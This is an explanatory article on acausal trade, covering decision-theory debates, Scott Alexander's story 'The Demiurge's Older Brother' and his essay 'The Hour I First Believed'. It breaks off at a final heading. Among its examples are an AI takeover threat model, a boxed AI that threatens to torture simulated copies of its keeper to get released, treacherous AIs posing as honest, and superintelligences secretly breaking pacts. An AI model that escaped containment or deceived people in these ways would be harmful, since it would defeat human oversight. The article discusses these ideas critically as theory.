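# Acausal trade in popular writing and fiction

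## What acausal trade is and how wikis and essays explain it

Acausal trade is a supposed form of cooperation between two agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do likewise. An agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an alien civilization or a computer program. The two might live in galaxies too far apart for a signal to pass between them, or one might live long after the other has died. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. The wiki entry *Acausal trade* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls it a "speculative form of cooperation". The case for it rests on arguments about how rational agents should make decisions.

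Those arguments took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who writes for the same community of self-described rationalists, brought its ideas to a much larger readership through his blog Slate Star Codex. He used acausal trade in a story, "The Demiurge's Older Brother", and in an essay about God, "The Hour I First Believed". Other readers learned of the idea through Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help create it. The standard popular explanation is LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry that Joshua Fox began in March 2012 and others have since edited.

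### The prisoner's dilemma and superrationality

The entry starts from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game that two players play once, without communicating. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a version with money in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Each player sends in "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

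Defecting pays $5 instead of $3 against a cooperator, and $1 instead of nothing against a defector. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who both see this get $1 each when they could have had $3. Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, supports defection because neither player's message has any effect on the other's.

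Hofstadter thought this analysis overlooked that if reason alone settles the answer, every perfect reasoner must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Two such players will either both cooperate and get $3 each or both defect and get $1 each, so cooperating is better. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who count on the others to do so too, superrational. He insisted that no mysterious influence passes between them. A superrational player would cooperate even if the other players' answers were already in envelopes on the table, because the others would have chosen by the same reasoning.

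Superrational players may also need to choose at random. In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty strangers each get an offer of a billion dollars. If exactly one player asks for the money, that player gets it; otherwise, nobody does. If all twenty must end up with the same policy, "always ask" and "never ask" both guarantee failure. The best shared policy is to ask with a probability of 1 in 20. The chance that exactly one player asks is then 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)^19, or about 38%, which gives each player a little under a 2% chance at the billion.

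Hofstadter argues that a player whose die comes up wrong should not ask anyway, because somebody who would ignore the die never really decided to abide by it. Later writers on acausal trade rely heavily on this idea, usually calling it precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no motive to carry out.

Hofstadter asked twenty friends, many of them scientists and writers, to choose one letter, C or D, to play against all nineteen others for real money. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. But fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than the argument. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result suggests that players who reason alike and know it are rare, but it does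 not refute the argument, which covers only such players.

### From similar agents to strangers

The computer scientist Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real* (2006), required only that the agents resemble each other closely enough for each to treat its own behavior, or its own source code, as evidence about the other's. An agent that finds itself cooperating can infer that its counterpart probably cooperates too. Drescher's "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation" (2009) also argues that a machine in a deterministic universe can make real choices. This is relevant to acausal trade because when an agent's choice follows from its makeup, a similar agent can work out that choice.

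Acausal trade does not require the partners to resemble each other. On LessWrong's account, they may have different designs and goals, and each may be unsure whether the other exists. They may be in different branches of the quantum multiverse, or so far apart that light from one can never reach the other. They cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, only on each being able to predict, at least roughly, whether the other will keep the bargain.

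How would anyone predict a stranger like that? An agent must first give some probability to the stranger's existence. A superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human, might reason that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so that other superintelligences probably exist somewhere. For predicting what the stranger will do, the entry lists four routes:

1. The agents know or guess each other's source code.
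2. They know that their minds are alike, so that each one's own thinking serves as a rough simulation of the other's.
3. They simulate each other outright, or work out each other's behavior by analysis.
4. They know only that the other is a powerful optimizer with a certain goal and a use for resources, and ask what the best possible program for that goal would do.

The fourth route requires the least knowledge and matters most, since it is the only one open to complete strangers. It also brings back some of the similarity that the entry had just dropped, because the partners may want different things but still have to reason about bargains in the same way. The editors argue, as Hofstadter did, that if one agent could do best by defecting, then by symmetry so could the other, and both would end up worse off.

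### A worked example

The entry illustrates the trade with two agents, T, which values time, and S, which values space. Each may land in a world rich in the resource it wants or in one rich in the other. The entry gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that T and S land independently, each with an even chance of a suitable world. A suitable world yields 10 units of value for its owner. An unsuitable world yields either 1 unit for its owner or 10 for the partner, as the owner chooses. In the trade, each agent follows a policy of using an unsuitable world to benefit its partner.

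| T's world | S's world | T's total without trade | T's total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| suits T | suits S | 10 | 10 |
| suits T | suits T | 10 | 20 |
| suits S | suits T | 1 | 10 |
| suits S | suits S | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **10** |

The average of 10 assumes that S certainly exists and reciprocates. If the probability of this is only q, T's expected total from trading is 5 + 5q, which exceeds 5.5 when q is greater than 0.1. The threshold is low because T gives up only unsuitable worlds, each worth one unit to T and ten to S.

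S "reciprocates" only if its help depends on T's policy. If S would help T regardless, T would do better to accept the help and keep the extra unit. For trading to be worthwhile, the probability that S helps must be more than 0.1 higher for a T that trades than for a T that does not. This depends on S's ability to tell the two apart.

An obvious objection is that an agent could cheat at the last moment, once its partner has committed. The editors reply that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict this and so would never have committed to a cheat. With the numbers above, the prediction need not be very accurate. If S certainly exists and judges T correctly with probability a, whichever policy T has, then T does better by being honest once a exceeds 0.55. The reply works if T can hide nothing from S, but it is much weaker if T can look like a trader until the end and then act otherwise.

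The entry lists other limits. Both agents must be clever enough to predict each other and to see the point of trading, and the weaker one must be able to offer something worth the stronger one's effort. If their goals are more complicated than "time" and "space", an agent may be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing. The editors suggest that it could spread its favors over many possible partners in proportion to their probability. They expect these favors to be returned well enough "in the limiting case of increasing super-intelligence", but do not show that they would be. When LessWrong reposted the entry in 2020, crediting Fox with most of the work, one commenter found it confusing and "full of dubious assertions".

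### Updateless decision theory and its critics

The LessWrong wiki calls acausal trade a special case of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum in 2009. Most agents revise their beliefs based on what they observe, then choose the act that seems best given those beliefs. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, even if doing so now leaves it worse off.

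Take q = 0.15 in the example. Before landing, T expects 5.75 from trading and 5.5 from going it alone, so trading wins. Now T finds itself in a world that suits S. From here, keeping the bargain has an expected value of 0.75 and breaking it is worth 1. An agent that reconsiders at this point will break the bargain, S will foresee as much, and the gain disappears. An updateless T keeps it. (An agent that follows causal decision theory would keep its unit at any value of q, since nothing it does can change what S does.)

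Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is closely related. Its followers choose as if they were deciding the output of an abstract computation that both they and anyone predicting them carry out. They still update their beliefs in the ordinary way. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed these ideas into functional decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

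Schwarz's plainest example is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing insane, because the victim already faces the threat and it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

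Defenders answer that the decision happens in more than one place. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3*, the pseudonymous blogger Heighn discusses a stranger case, in which a predictor creates only people who would cut off their own legs. Heighn argues that the same decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, where refusing means never coming into existence. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn's opponent omnizoid grants that the agents Heighn favors do better on average, but denies that this settles what is rational for somebody already in the situation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides of the wider dispute are answering different questions, and this may well be true of Heighn and omnizoid. At q = 0.15, "which policy should T adopt?" and "what should T do now?" have different answers.

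Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. They may meet fewer blackmailers over a lifetime, but among people facing one, those who pay do better. He adds a case called Procreation, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Under the theory, he should have children and be miserable, because if its followers stayed childless, he would probably not exist. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn objects that the comparison is unfair because only the follower of functional decision theory has a father whose choice depends on that theory, and that if everyone's father shared his child's theory, followers of causal decision theory would not be born.

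Schwarz also makes a more technical objection, which is more damaging to acausal trade. A decision theory of this kind is in effect a mathematical function from problems to choices. To compare two options, its followers must ask what would happen if the function gave an output that it does not give. That is like asking what would happen if 7 were even, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as an open problem. T has the same problem, because the value of trading depends on what S would do if T's reasoning reached a different conclusion.

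Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A causal decision theorist who cares about the other prisoner will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma, and a vengeful one will defy a blackmailer. Similarly, a T that cared about S's goals would give up its unsuitable world without predicting anything, but this would be a gift that S would not have to repay.

### Later explainers

More recent writers have used everyday examples to explain the idea. Adam Jermyn's *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* (2022) starts with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but a voter may reason that people with similar views think alike, so that "I should vote" amounts to "we should all vote". Jermyn explains recycling the same way, and also dieting, where people coordinate with their own future selves. People don't seem to apply this reasoning to taxes, since hardly anyone pays extra voluntarily,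 even among those who want higher taxes. Jermyn guesses that because so few people do it, there is no large group of like-minded payers for anyone's choice to be correlated with.

Commenters had simpler explanations. One was that people vote because it is normal, and don't pay extra tax because that isn't. Others suspected that people say "what if everyone thought that way?" after they have already decided. Another explanation was that election counts are public, so turnout can influence later voters through ordinary cause and effect. Jermyn answered that recycling sends hardly any such signal, and doubted that people would vote very differently if nobody saw the counts until the polls closed. Even if Jermyn is right about all of these cases, they are examples of superrationality among similar people with a common aim, so they lend little support to the idea of bargains with strangers.

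A pseudonymous LessWrong post of March 2026 offered a different explanation, starting from ordinary trade. Ordinary trades involve a meeting to agree terms and a check that each side has delivered, though people often manage without one or the other. The post described a trade with neither as a bet based on information. In its example, a historian learns that a vanished civilization gave to charity to reward people who left apples in certain spots, and suspects that its descendants still do. Leaving an apple might then be a reasonable gamble. One reader pointed out that the descendants would presumably look for the apple, which makes the arrangement partly causal. Another thought "trade" was the wrong word and described the subject as coordination, in which agents in different places each carry out their part of a shared policy. For this reader, the hard question was how the agents come to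 share that policy.

Aram Ebtekar doubted that strangers could get that far. In *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* (2025), Ebtekar imagines wanting the multiverse full of triangles and doing a favor for some agent elsewhere who will make triangles in return. One worry is that agents who spend resources on such favors should lose out to neighbors who don't. In several replies, commenters argued that a civilization able to rearrange stars need not fear natural selection. Ebtekar's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that for every universe that rewards an act, another rewards its opposite, and there is no objective way to decide which deserves more weight. If T has a second possible partner, as likely and as generous as S, who rewards T for *not* helping S, the two rewards cancel, and T does half a unit better by keeping its world for itself.

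Some commenters replied that an agent could limit itself to partners it has reason to expect, such as those in nearby quantum branches that share its physics and much of its history. Ebtekar agreed that both objections are considerably weaker there.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, assumes such cooperation is feasible and asks what it would lead to. Universes presumably differ in what they can make easily. If each made what it was comparatively best at, for whoever valued that most, everyone could end up with more of what they want. A civilization that filled its universe with its own favorite goods would be like a defector in the prisoner's dilemma. Stein-Perlman concludes that our universe would mostly be devoted to whatever it is good at producing. An earlier post from the Foundational Research Institute had already urged people to work on their comparative advantage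 among the priorities of many value systems instead of on their own top priority.

No goods cross between universes in acausal trade, and one reader asked how anyone could benefit from things that never arrive. Stein-Perlman replied that the basic case depends on people caring about what exists in other universes, as he does. Another reader objected that what other universes produce is fixed from our point of view, so no sacrifice we make can increase it. Stein-Perlman answered that a civilization with mature technology could simulate other civilizations and cooperate only with those that cooperate, so choosing a policy also determines what good predictors will expect.

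## Bargaining with an unseen rival in "The Demiurge's Older Brother"

Scott Alexander's "The Demiurge's Older Brother" is a short science fiction story in which a newborn superintelligence negotiates with a stronger one it has never met. Gwern.net files an early version under 2011. After his old site went down, Alexander reposted the story on Slate Star Codex in March 2017, dating it to about five years earlier. The plot is the same in both versions, but the pronoun for the superintelligences is "ve" in the early one and "it" in the repost.

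### The plot as an argument

The story opens near the center of the galaxy, more than two billion years ago. The inhabitants of a dying planet have built 9-tsiak, a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize a quantity called A. Within milliseconds of waking, 9-tsiak reasons that in a universe 12.8 billion years old, it is almost surely not the first of its kind. A rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would want to remove it. 9-tsiak could not win a war, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons powerful enough to let it negotiate some terms of surrender. It decides to settle those terms immediately, so it models the rival it most fears in a sealed-off part of its own mind and opens negotiations with a threat.

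The model, Older Brother, replies that it is scared. It is the oldest by definition, but it did not know this when it woke. It had the same kind of evidence as 9-tsiak, drew the same conclusion and spent its own first milliseconds negotiating a surrender. So before finding out which is stronger, both would agree that the stronger will protect the weaker and its values, as long as this is not too inconvenient. They might perform a "values handshake", in which both adopt a weighted mixture of their goals, or the weaker might keep its own star system and do as it likes there.

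Older Brother then also demands that 9-tsiak spare every civilization that might one day build a superintelligence, because Older Brother cannot promote its values if it never exists. 9-tsiak must also hide from these civilizations, sending no signals or probes and disguising any large engineering works nearby, because even a glimpse could change a civilization's values and therefore what it builds. 9-tsiak objects that beings who do not exist have no leverage, but gives in.

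The last scene takes place on Earth in 2114. A man called Alban asks the Demiurge, a sixty-year-old superintelligence, about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens despite so many stars and so much time. "What happened to them all?" he asks. "I did," it answers. Older superintelligences left Earth alone because they had bargained with a mind that did not yet exist. Alban walks out under a fake star in a fake sky, presumably part of the disguise.

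The promise to compromise is not acausal trade in the strict sense, because 9-tsiak and its rival expect to meet one day. 9-tsiak uses prediction only to work out the terms in advance. The promise to spare young civilizations is closer to acausal trade, because the other party may never exist.

### Is compromise better than a fight?

"The Demiurge's Older Brother" illustrates the compromise with two stars a thousand light-years apart, whose civilizations are at about the same stage of development. A superintelligence that wakes at one star cannot know whether another woke at the other star during the past thousand years, so it has about an even chance of being first. According to the story, the compromise replaces a 50% chance of annihilation with near-certain survival.

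Whether this is a gain depends on what the superintelligence wants. Suppose the two stars together are worth 100 units of resources. Fighting gives an even chance of 100 or nothing, or 50 on average, while keeping one star each gives each side 50 for certain. An agent that values every unit equally has no reason to prefer either. A reader of the repost, aphyer, made this point with paperclip maximizers, imaginary AIs that want only paperclips. A maximizer that values every paperclip equally would rather have a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them than a guaranteed half. A maximizer that values each additional paperclip less than the last would take the deal. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the fight is worth 5 to it and the compromise about 7.07.

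Whether an agent accepts an equal split also depends on its probability p of being the stronger. A fight is worth 10p to the square-root agent, which will accept an equal split until p passes about 0.71. An agent that values every unit equally will refuse once p passes 0.5. Another reader, Eponymous, saw that this is a problem for superintelligences born early in the history of the universe, which have good reason to think they are first. They would hold out for a larger share or refuse to deal at all. This also weakens the story's answer to the Fermi paradox, since a single early refuser could overrun the galaxy. The reader Naclador concluded that either there are no very old superintelligences or the oldest is too far away to have reached Earth.

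War may also destroy what both sides want. If it burns 20 of the 100 units, fighting is worth only 40 on average, and even the agent that values every unit equally will compromise. Luke Perrin, another reader, thought that how much the weaker side could destroy depended on the weapons. If it can ruin nearly all of the stronger side's stars, the two will bargain almost as equals. If it can ruin only its own, it is in a much worse position, and if nobody can destroy a star quickly, the weaker side can only enjoy what it has until the other arrives. 9-tsiak is counting on its superweapons. Even so, the prospect of such destruction does not guarantee peace. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that war always looks wasteful in hindsight, but a strategy that risks war can still be the best choice for an agent that is unsure about its opponent.

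A values handshake can do better than dividing the stars if the same resources can serve both goals. Suppose one superintelligence wants computation and the other wants warm planets. Computers give off heat, so a shared design might give each of them 80 units' worth of what it wants, compared with 50 from dividing the stars. This gain doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Older Brother expects a gain because most value systems are not direct opposites, but goals that aren't opposites can still compete for the same resources. Metal used for paperclips, for example, can't also be used for staples.

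Some readers worried that after enough handshakes, 9-tsiak would hardly be pursuing A any more. Dilution alone does no harm. If a hundred superintelligences with one star each pool their stars and give every goal a weight of 1%, each goal still gets a star's worth of effort. An older superintelligence loses out when a newcomer brings less than it takes, which can happen because 9-tsiak expects "complete equality" with all its predecessors. If an old superintelligence with 99 stars met a newborn with one, equality would cut the effort devoted to the older one's goal from 99 stars' worth to 50. The older one would then be better off breaking the rule, even though it would have welcomed it when it was young and frightened.

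Human powers could face a similar problem. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes a deal before advanced AI arrives. One power then pulls ahead, and by that point it is too late to negotiate, so the others get nothing. In an alternative future, a power-sharing agreement holds because AI helps the parties bind themselves and third parties enforce the terms. 9-tsiak has no third party to enforce a deal. The reader MartMart suspected that superintelligences would keep the ability to break promises because it would be so useful. Eponymous agreed that the question depends on an arms race between lying and detecting lies, and that the story assumes one outcome.

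Another problem is that 9-tsiak supplies both halves of the conversation. The reader rahien.din suspected that it had merely rediscovered the assumptions in its own programming and taken them for universal principles. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects more generally that the partners know only what they can deduce about each other from their picture of the universe as a whole, and that possible partners far outnumber the atoms in the visible universe. 9-tsiak gets around this by modeling one generic rival and assuming that all the others would say the same.

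### Bargaining by those who may never exist

To protect its creators, Older Brother threatens to destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared them. 9-tsiak replies that Older Brother will already exist by the time it can do this, so it will have no motive to carry out the threat.

Older Brother answers by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and offers a ride to town in return for money on arrival. The driver is good at telling who will pay. Once in town, the traveler gains nothing by paying, but the driver leaves behind anyone who would refuse for that reason, so it is better to be the kind of person who pays. Older Brother says it will likewise act as if its choices could determine whether it ever came into existence.

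The comparison is weaker than it looks because the hitchhiker is alive in the desert and can resolve there to pay. Older Brother can't resolve anything before its creation, since it must already exist to consider the question. A reader, Loquat, similarly objected that nothing an AI does can undo its own creation. Loquat suggested that its best policy might be to make peace with the superintelligences it meets and conquer any civilization that could build another, and called this the "market collusion" theory of AI.

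Stuart Armstrong discussed the same problem in a 2017 LessWrong series, calling it "non-existence insurance". He compared it with the counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks you for $100 after a coin toss, but would have rewarded you if the coin had landed the other way and it had predicted you would pay. An agent that considers this before the toss profits by committing to pay, but one that first hears of it after losing gains nothing by paying and should keep the money. Nobody can make such a commitment before they exist, so if a predictor tells you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different values, you gain nothing by serving those values now.

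Armstrong allows exceptions, and the story may fall under one. If two agents had been simulated before they existed, their simulations could have made a deal, and an agent that is unsure whether it is the simulation may benefit from agreeing to one. Older Brother is a simulation, and 9-tsiak cannot rule out that it is one too, run by some other superintelligence to decide whether to spare its creators.

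Another exception is a large network of agents that enforces the deal. Suppose a superintelligence loses 1 unit by sparing a civilization, but loses 50 if an enforcer finds out that it has a policy of destroying them. It then does better to spare them if the chance of being found out is above 2%. But this is ordinary prudence about enforcers who do exist, and they need their own motive to enforce the deal. Loquat pointed out that a superintelligence may have grown strong by conquering young civilizations, which would make it dangerous to punish.

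The demand for secrecy is a problem because some possible superintelligences would want silence and others would want a signal. The reader Seth imagined a civilization that changes its religion after seeing stars go out, then builds a superintelligence with the new values. That superintelligence would owe its existence to the interference and would be glad of it. Ebtekar's possible universes raise a similar problem, since they reward opposite acts.

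### Would a real superintelligence spare humans?

Some researchers have proposed this kind of bargain as a last resort. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Value porosity* announcement describes a draft by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which acausal trade could be part of a "Hail Mary" approach if humanity needs to control an AI before learning how. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) addresses unfriendly AIs directly and argues that exterminating humanity is not in their interest.

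In "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" (2022), Nate Soares rejected the hope that decision theory would lead an AI to cooperate with humans. He argues that an AI that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does so only because it gets more of what it wants that way. The same AI would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, and Soares thinks humans would probably be like the rock. To trade with an AI, humans would have to release it only if it was going to keep its word, but a treacherous AI could look just like an honest one. People who understood its mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build a friendly AI instead.

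Soares also considers a plan to confuse the AI. Humans would promise to run many copies of it later and reward those that had been generous, so that it could not be sure it was the original. But if it hands over half the universe and gets 1% back, it ends up with 51% when it could have kept everything.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts much of this but offers the AI more. Humans in worlds where they succeed in building friendly AI would simulate many worlds like ours in which an unfriendly AI takes over, and would give ten real planets to each AI that let people live freely on Earth. An AI that could not tell whether it was in a simulation would lose one planet by sparing Earth if its world was real, and gain ten if it was simulated. On these numbers, sparing Earth is the better choice when the chance of being in a simulation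 is above 1 in 11. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, Matolcsi would use physical planets with fake stars around them.

A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay had already suggested much the same plan. Soares objected that humanity's success or failure may be almost settled, so that the worlds where it succeeds are too rare to compensate the AIs in the others. Matolcsi answered that any civilization roughly like ours could provide the reward, and that a few willing people would be enough. Like the hitchhiker who has reached town, those people would have to keep their side of the bargain when they were already safe. Matolcsi also admits that the AI might think of many other possible simulators who want different things. And if letting people live delayed the AI's expansion by a year, the AI could lose up to a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach. That is far more than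 ten planets, so the reward would have to grow to match, though Matolcsi thinks humanity could provide it.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, argued in reply to Soares that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many humans and infinitely many unfriendly AIs, so the two sides should split it evenly. A commenter objected that comparing two infinities gives no definite answer, and that a method of weighting them could leave the two sides with very unequal bargaining power.

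*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* makes the argument closest to Alexander's story. A superintelligence that expects to meet others might keep its creators alive to show that it can be trusted. If it followed causal decision theory, it would do this only as long as it expected to benefit. Functional decision theory would give it a stronger reason, because its choice would be linked to the choices of similar minds elsewhere. The essay draws on the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilizations are so rare and young that their light has not reached us yet. The model would explain the Fermi paradox without any bargain.

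The essay acknowledges two weak points. If strangers cannot check how humans are faring, the superintelligence could kill the humans and fake the evidence. The superintelligence might also decide that humans are dangerous because they could build a rival, which was Loquat's reason for conquering young civilizations.

The small sacrifice needed to spare Earth doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to do it either. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of what a superintelligence would get from the Sun. He likens this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, and expects a refusal in both cases. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is more hopeful, with a rough guess of a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes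 over. But acausal trade is only one of the reasons it gives why AIs might spare people. They might also care about humans a little, or meet aliens who would give them something in return.

Henry Thompson (2025) argues that ordinary economic incentives could restrain a superintelligence. If people can flee from one superintelligence to a rival, each has a reason to treat them better. A superintelligence with no rivals would profit from keeping people productive, and one with no long-term stake would still have to trade fairly if people could withhold future output. These incentives all depend on humans producing something worth having. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that an AI trained to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate, because several parties have to work out cooperation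 with one another. In "The Demiurge's Older Brother", however, 9-tsiak works out cooperation alone in its first moments.

### Counterfactual terrorists

Readers joked about the story in the comments on the repost. One, suntzuanime, recommended a policy of murdering every younger brother, reasoning that anyone not yet murdered must be the oldest.

Another reader, Jacob, drafted an ultimatum to alien AIs. Jacob planned to found a political party soon that would secretly build a weaponized AI. The AI would annihilate anyone who had not committed within ten seconds to be nice to humans and send them chocolate. Jacob admitted that the plan would probably fail but asked whether the aliens were willing to take the risk. Like Older Brother, Jacob made a threat on behalf of a machine that might never exist, and anyone else with a transmitter could demand something different. The reader sidereal's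 policy in such cases was not to negotiate with "counterfactual terrorists."

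## How "The Hour I First Believed" argues from acausal trade to God

The superintelligences in "The Demiurge's Older Brother" share a galaxy and expect to meet. "The Hour I First Believed", an essay Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex on 1 April 2018, extends their bargain to every possible universe and argues that the result would be something very like God. The date fell during Passover. Alexander cites a Jewish tradition that laypeople should speculate about God only during Passover, and an atheist one that they should do so only on April Fools' Day, because then they can say they were kidding.

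How seriously he meant the essay is unclear. In the comments, he promised that the following year he would prove the existence of an omniscient "space Dawkins", named after the atheist writer Richard Dawkins. But he also defended the essay's view of consciousness at length and without jokes, and near the end he raises a complication that he says he still needs to think through. One reader suspected him of deliberately planting a false step. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on a personal wiki, takes the whole essay seriously and goes through it claim by claim.

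### Three more ingredients

Alexander combines acausal trade and values handshakes with three other ideas. The first is the counterfactual mugging, which Armstrong used in discussing non-existence insurance. In Alexander's version, God asks you for $5 after a coin lands heads, and would have given you $1,000,000 on tails if He had predicted that you would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50. An updateless agent still pays after the coin lands heads, even though paying now just costs it $5.

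Alexander thinks this gets us most of the way to morality. A poor person could tell a rich one, "If I were rich and you were poor, I would have helped you, provided I predicted that you would do the same for me." This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Alexander admits that the argument leaves out some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict the rich one's thoughts.

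A reader, Desertopa, objected that some other agent might just as easily punish people for being willing to pay, which is much the same problem as Ebtekar's opposite universes. In Alexander's example, God answers this objection by announcing the rules. The objection is much stronger for superintelligences in separate universes, because nobody announces any rules to them.

Simulation capture is Alexander's name for an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of the keeper, all hearing the same words, and that it will torture the copies unless the keeper lets it out. If this is true, the keeper has a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the original, so all of them, including the original, have a reason to open the box. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that the idea probably goes back to a 2004 paper by the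 philosopher Adam Elga.

Another reader, vakusdrake, pointed out that the keeper has no way to check the AI's story. An AI that can lie gains nothing by actually running the copies, so the threat is credible only from an AI known to be honest. Christiano argued that it is better to respond to promised rewards, which bring free things, but not to threats of torture, because people who respond to threats will sometimes be tortured. This helps Alexander's argument, since his God mostly offers rewards.

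The last ingredient is the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every logically consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe. Alexander adds that simpler universes exist "more". He does not say exactly how this would work, but one way is to halve a universe's weight for every extra bit needed to describe its laws and starting conditions. A universe that took ten more bits to describe than ours would then count for 1/1,024 as much. The argument needs some weighting of this kind, because otherwise a superintelligence would have infinitely many universes to consider and no reason to start with any of them. Alexander gives no evidence that the multiverse exists.

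### From trade to God

The argument then has eight steps:

1. In each universe, life leads to civilization and then to a superintelligence that takes complete control.
2. Superintelligences cannot affect other universes, but they can work out from first principles what the simplest ones contain.
3. They trade acausally. A superintelligence that wants to protect sentient beings might turn an uninhabited star into paperclips, and in exchange a paperclip maximizer elsewhere would spare a young civilization.
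4. Merging values is more efficient than making every trade separately. So superintelligences estimate what others exist and adopt the average of everyone's values.
5. Joining this pact is always better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence joins.
6. The members may give weak members extra weight, since each would have wanted this if it had been weak itself.
7. The pact then maximizes the total utility of all its members, which is what utilitarians mean by the moral law.
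8. The merged "superentity" cares about mortals in universes it does not control, and can reward them by simulating them when they die.

Alexander concludes that there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and logically necessary being, identical to the moral law, that watches human behavior and may reward or punish people after death. The argument does not support all of this. The reader Angra Mainyu noted that a being that cannot affect other universes is not all-powerful. Alexander also describes the superentity as "spawning" all possible worlds, but in Tegmark's multiverse they exist without anybody making them. Irenist, a Catholic reader, objected that a collection of very powerful computers would not be God, because God is being itself and not one powerful being among others.

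The essay's central idea was about nine years old when the essay appeared. Issawiki quotes a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai asked whether all sufficiently intelligent agents, in all possible worlds, should adopt one set of preferences as a compromise. Vladimir Nesov thought so, and suggested that each agent's share in the compromise would depend on how likely it had been to exist. An unfriendly AI might wipe out humanity, realize later that humans could well have built a friendly AI instead, and restore them from whatever information was left. Another commenter doubted this, because so many other sets of values could have existed that human values would get almost no share.

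### Finding the other members

The first step may fail in many universes. Issawiki suggests that several AIs could compete in one universe without any of them gaining control. An AI that begins with causal decision theory might also never trade. It would improve itself by that theory's standards, which give it no reason to do favors for a universe it cannot affect. Universes like these would be isolated and left out of the pact.

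Several readers thought the second step was impossible. One of them, jonm, described an infinite regress in which superintelligence A models universe B, which contains a superintelligence modeling A's universe, which contains A, and so on. Peter Gerdes gave a simpler example with two players. One resolves to do the opposite of what it predicts the other will do, and the other resolves to do the same as the first. If the first cooperates, so does the second, but then the first should have defected. The same problem arises in reverse if the first defects. So they cannot both be perfect predictors, and assuming that they are excludes some kinds of player.

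The reader youzicha answered that the players can use proofs instead of simulations. Each cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such players will cooperate. This avoids the regress, but only for players who already have each other's source code. A superintelligence would have to work out its partner's code from the laws of another universe.

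Another reader, sammy, noticed that simulation may be possible in only one direction. A superintelligence in a complicated universe could simulate simpler universes, but nobody in those could simulate it, so its possible partners would know too little about it to make a deal.

Alexander can fall back on rough estimates, since he only asks his superintelligences to calculate the most likely distribution of others. But rough estimates make cheating possible. The reader deciusbrutus imagined "superduperintelligences" that join the pact, take the benefits and then secretly break their promises. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the others would foresee this, and that a member that has rewritten its own goals will no longer want to cheat. His reply works if the others can verify the rewriting, but it doesn't answer beleester's suggestion that a stronger mind could trick a weaker one into thinking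 that its simulation was accurate.

### Whether joining pays

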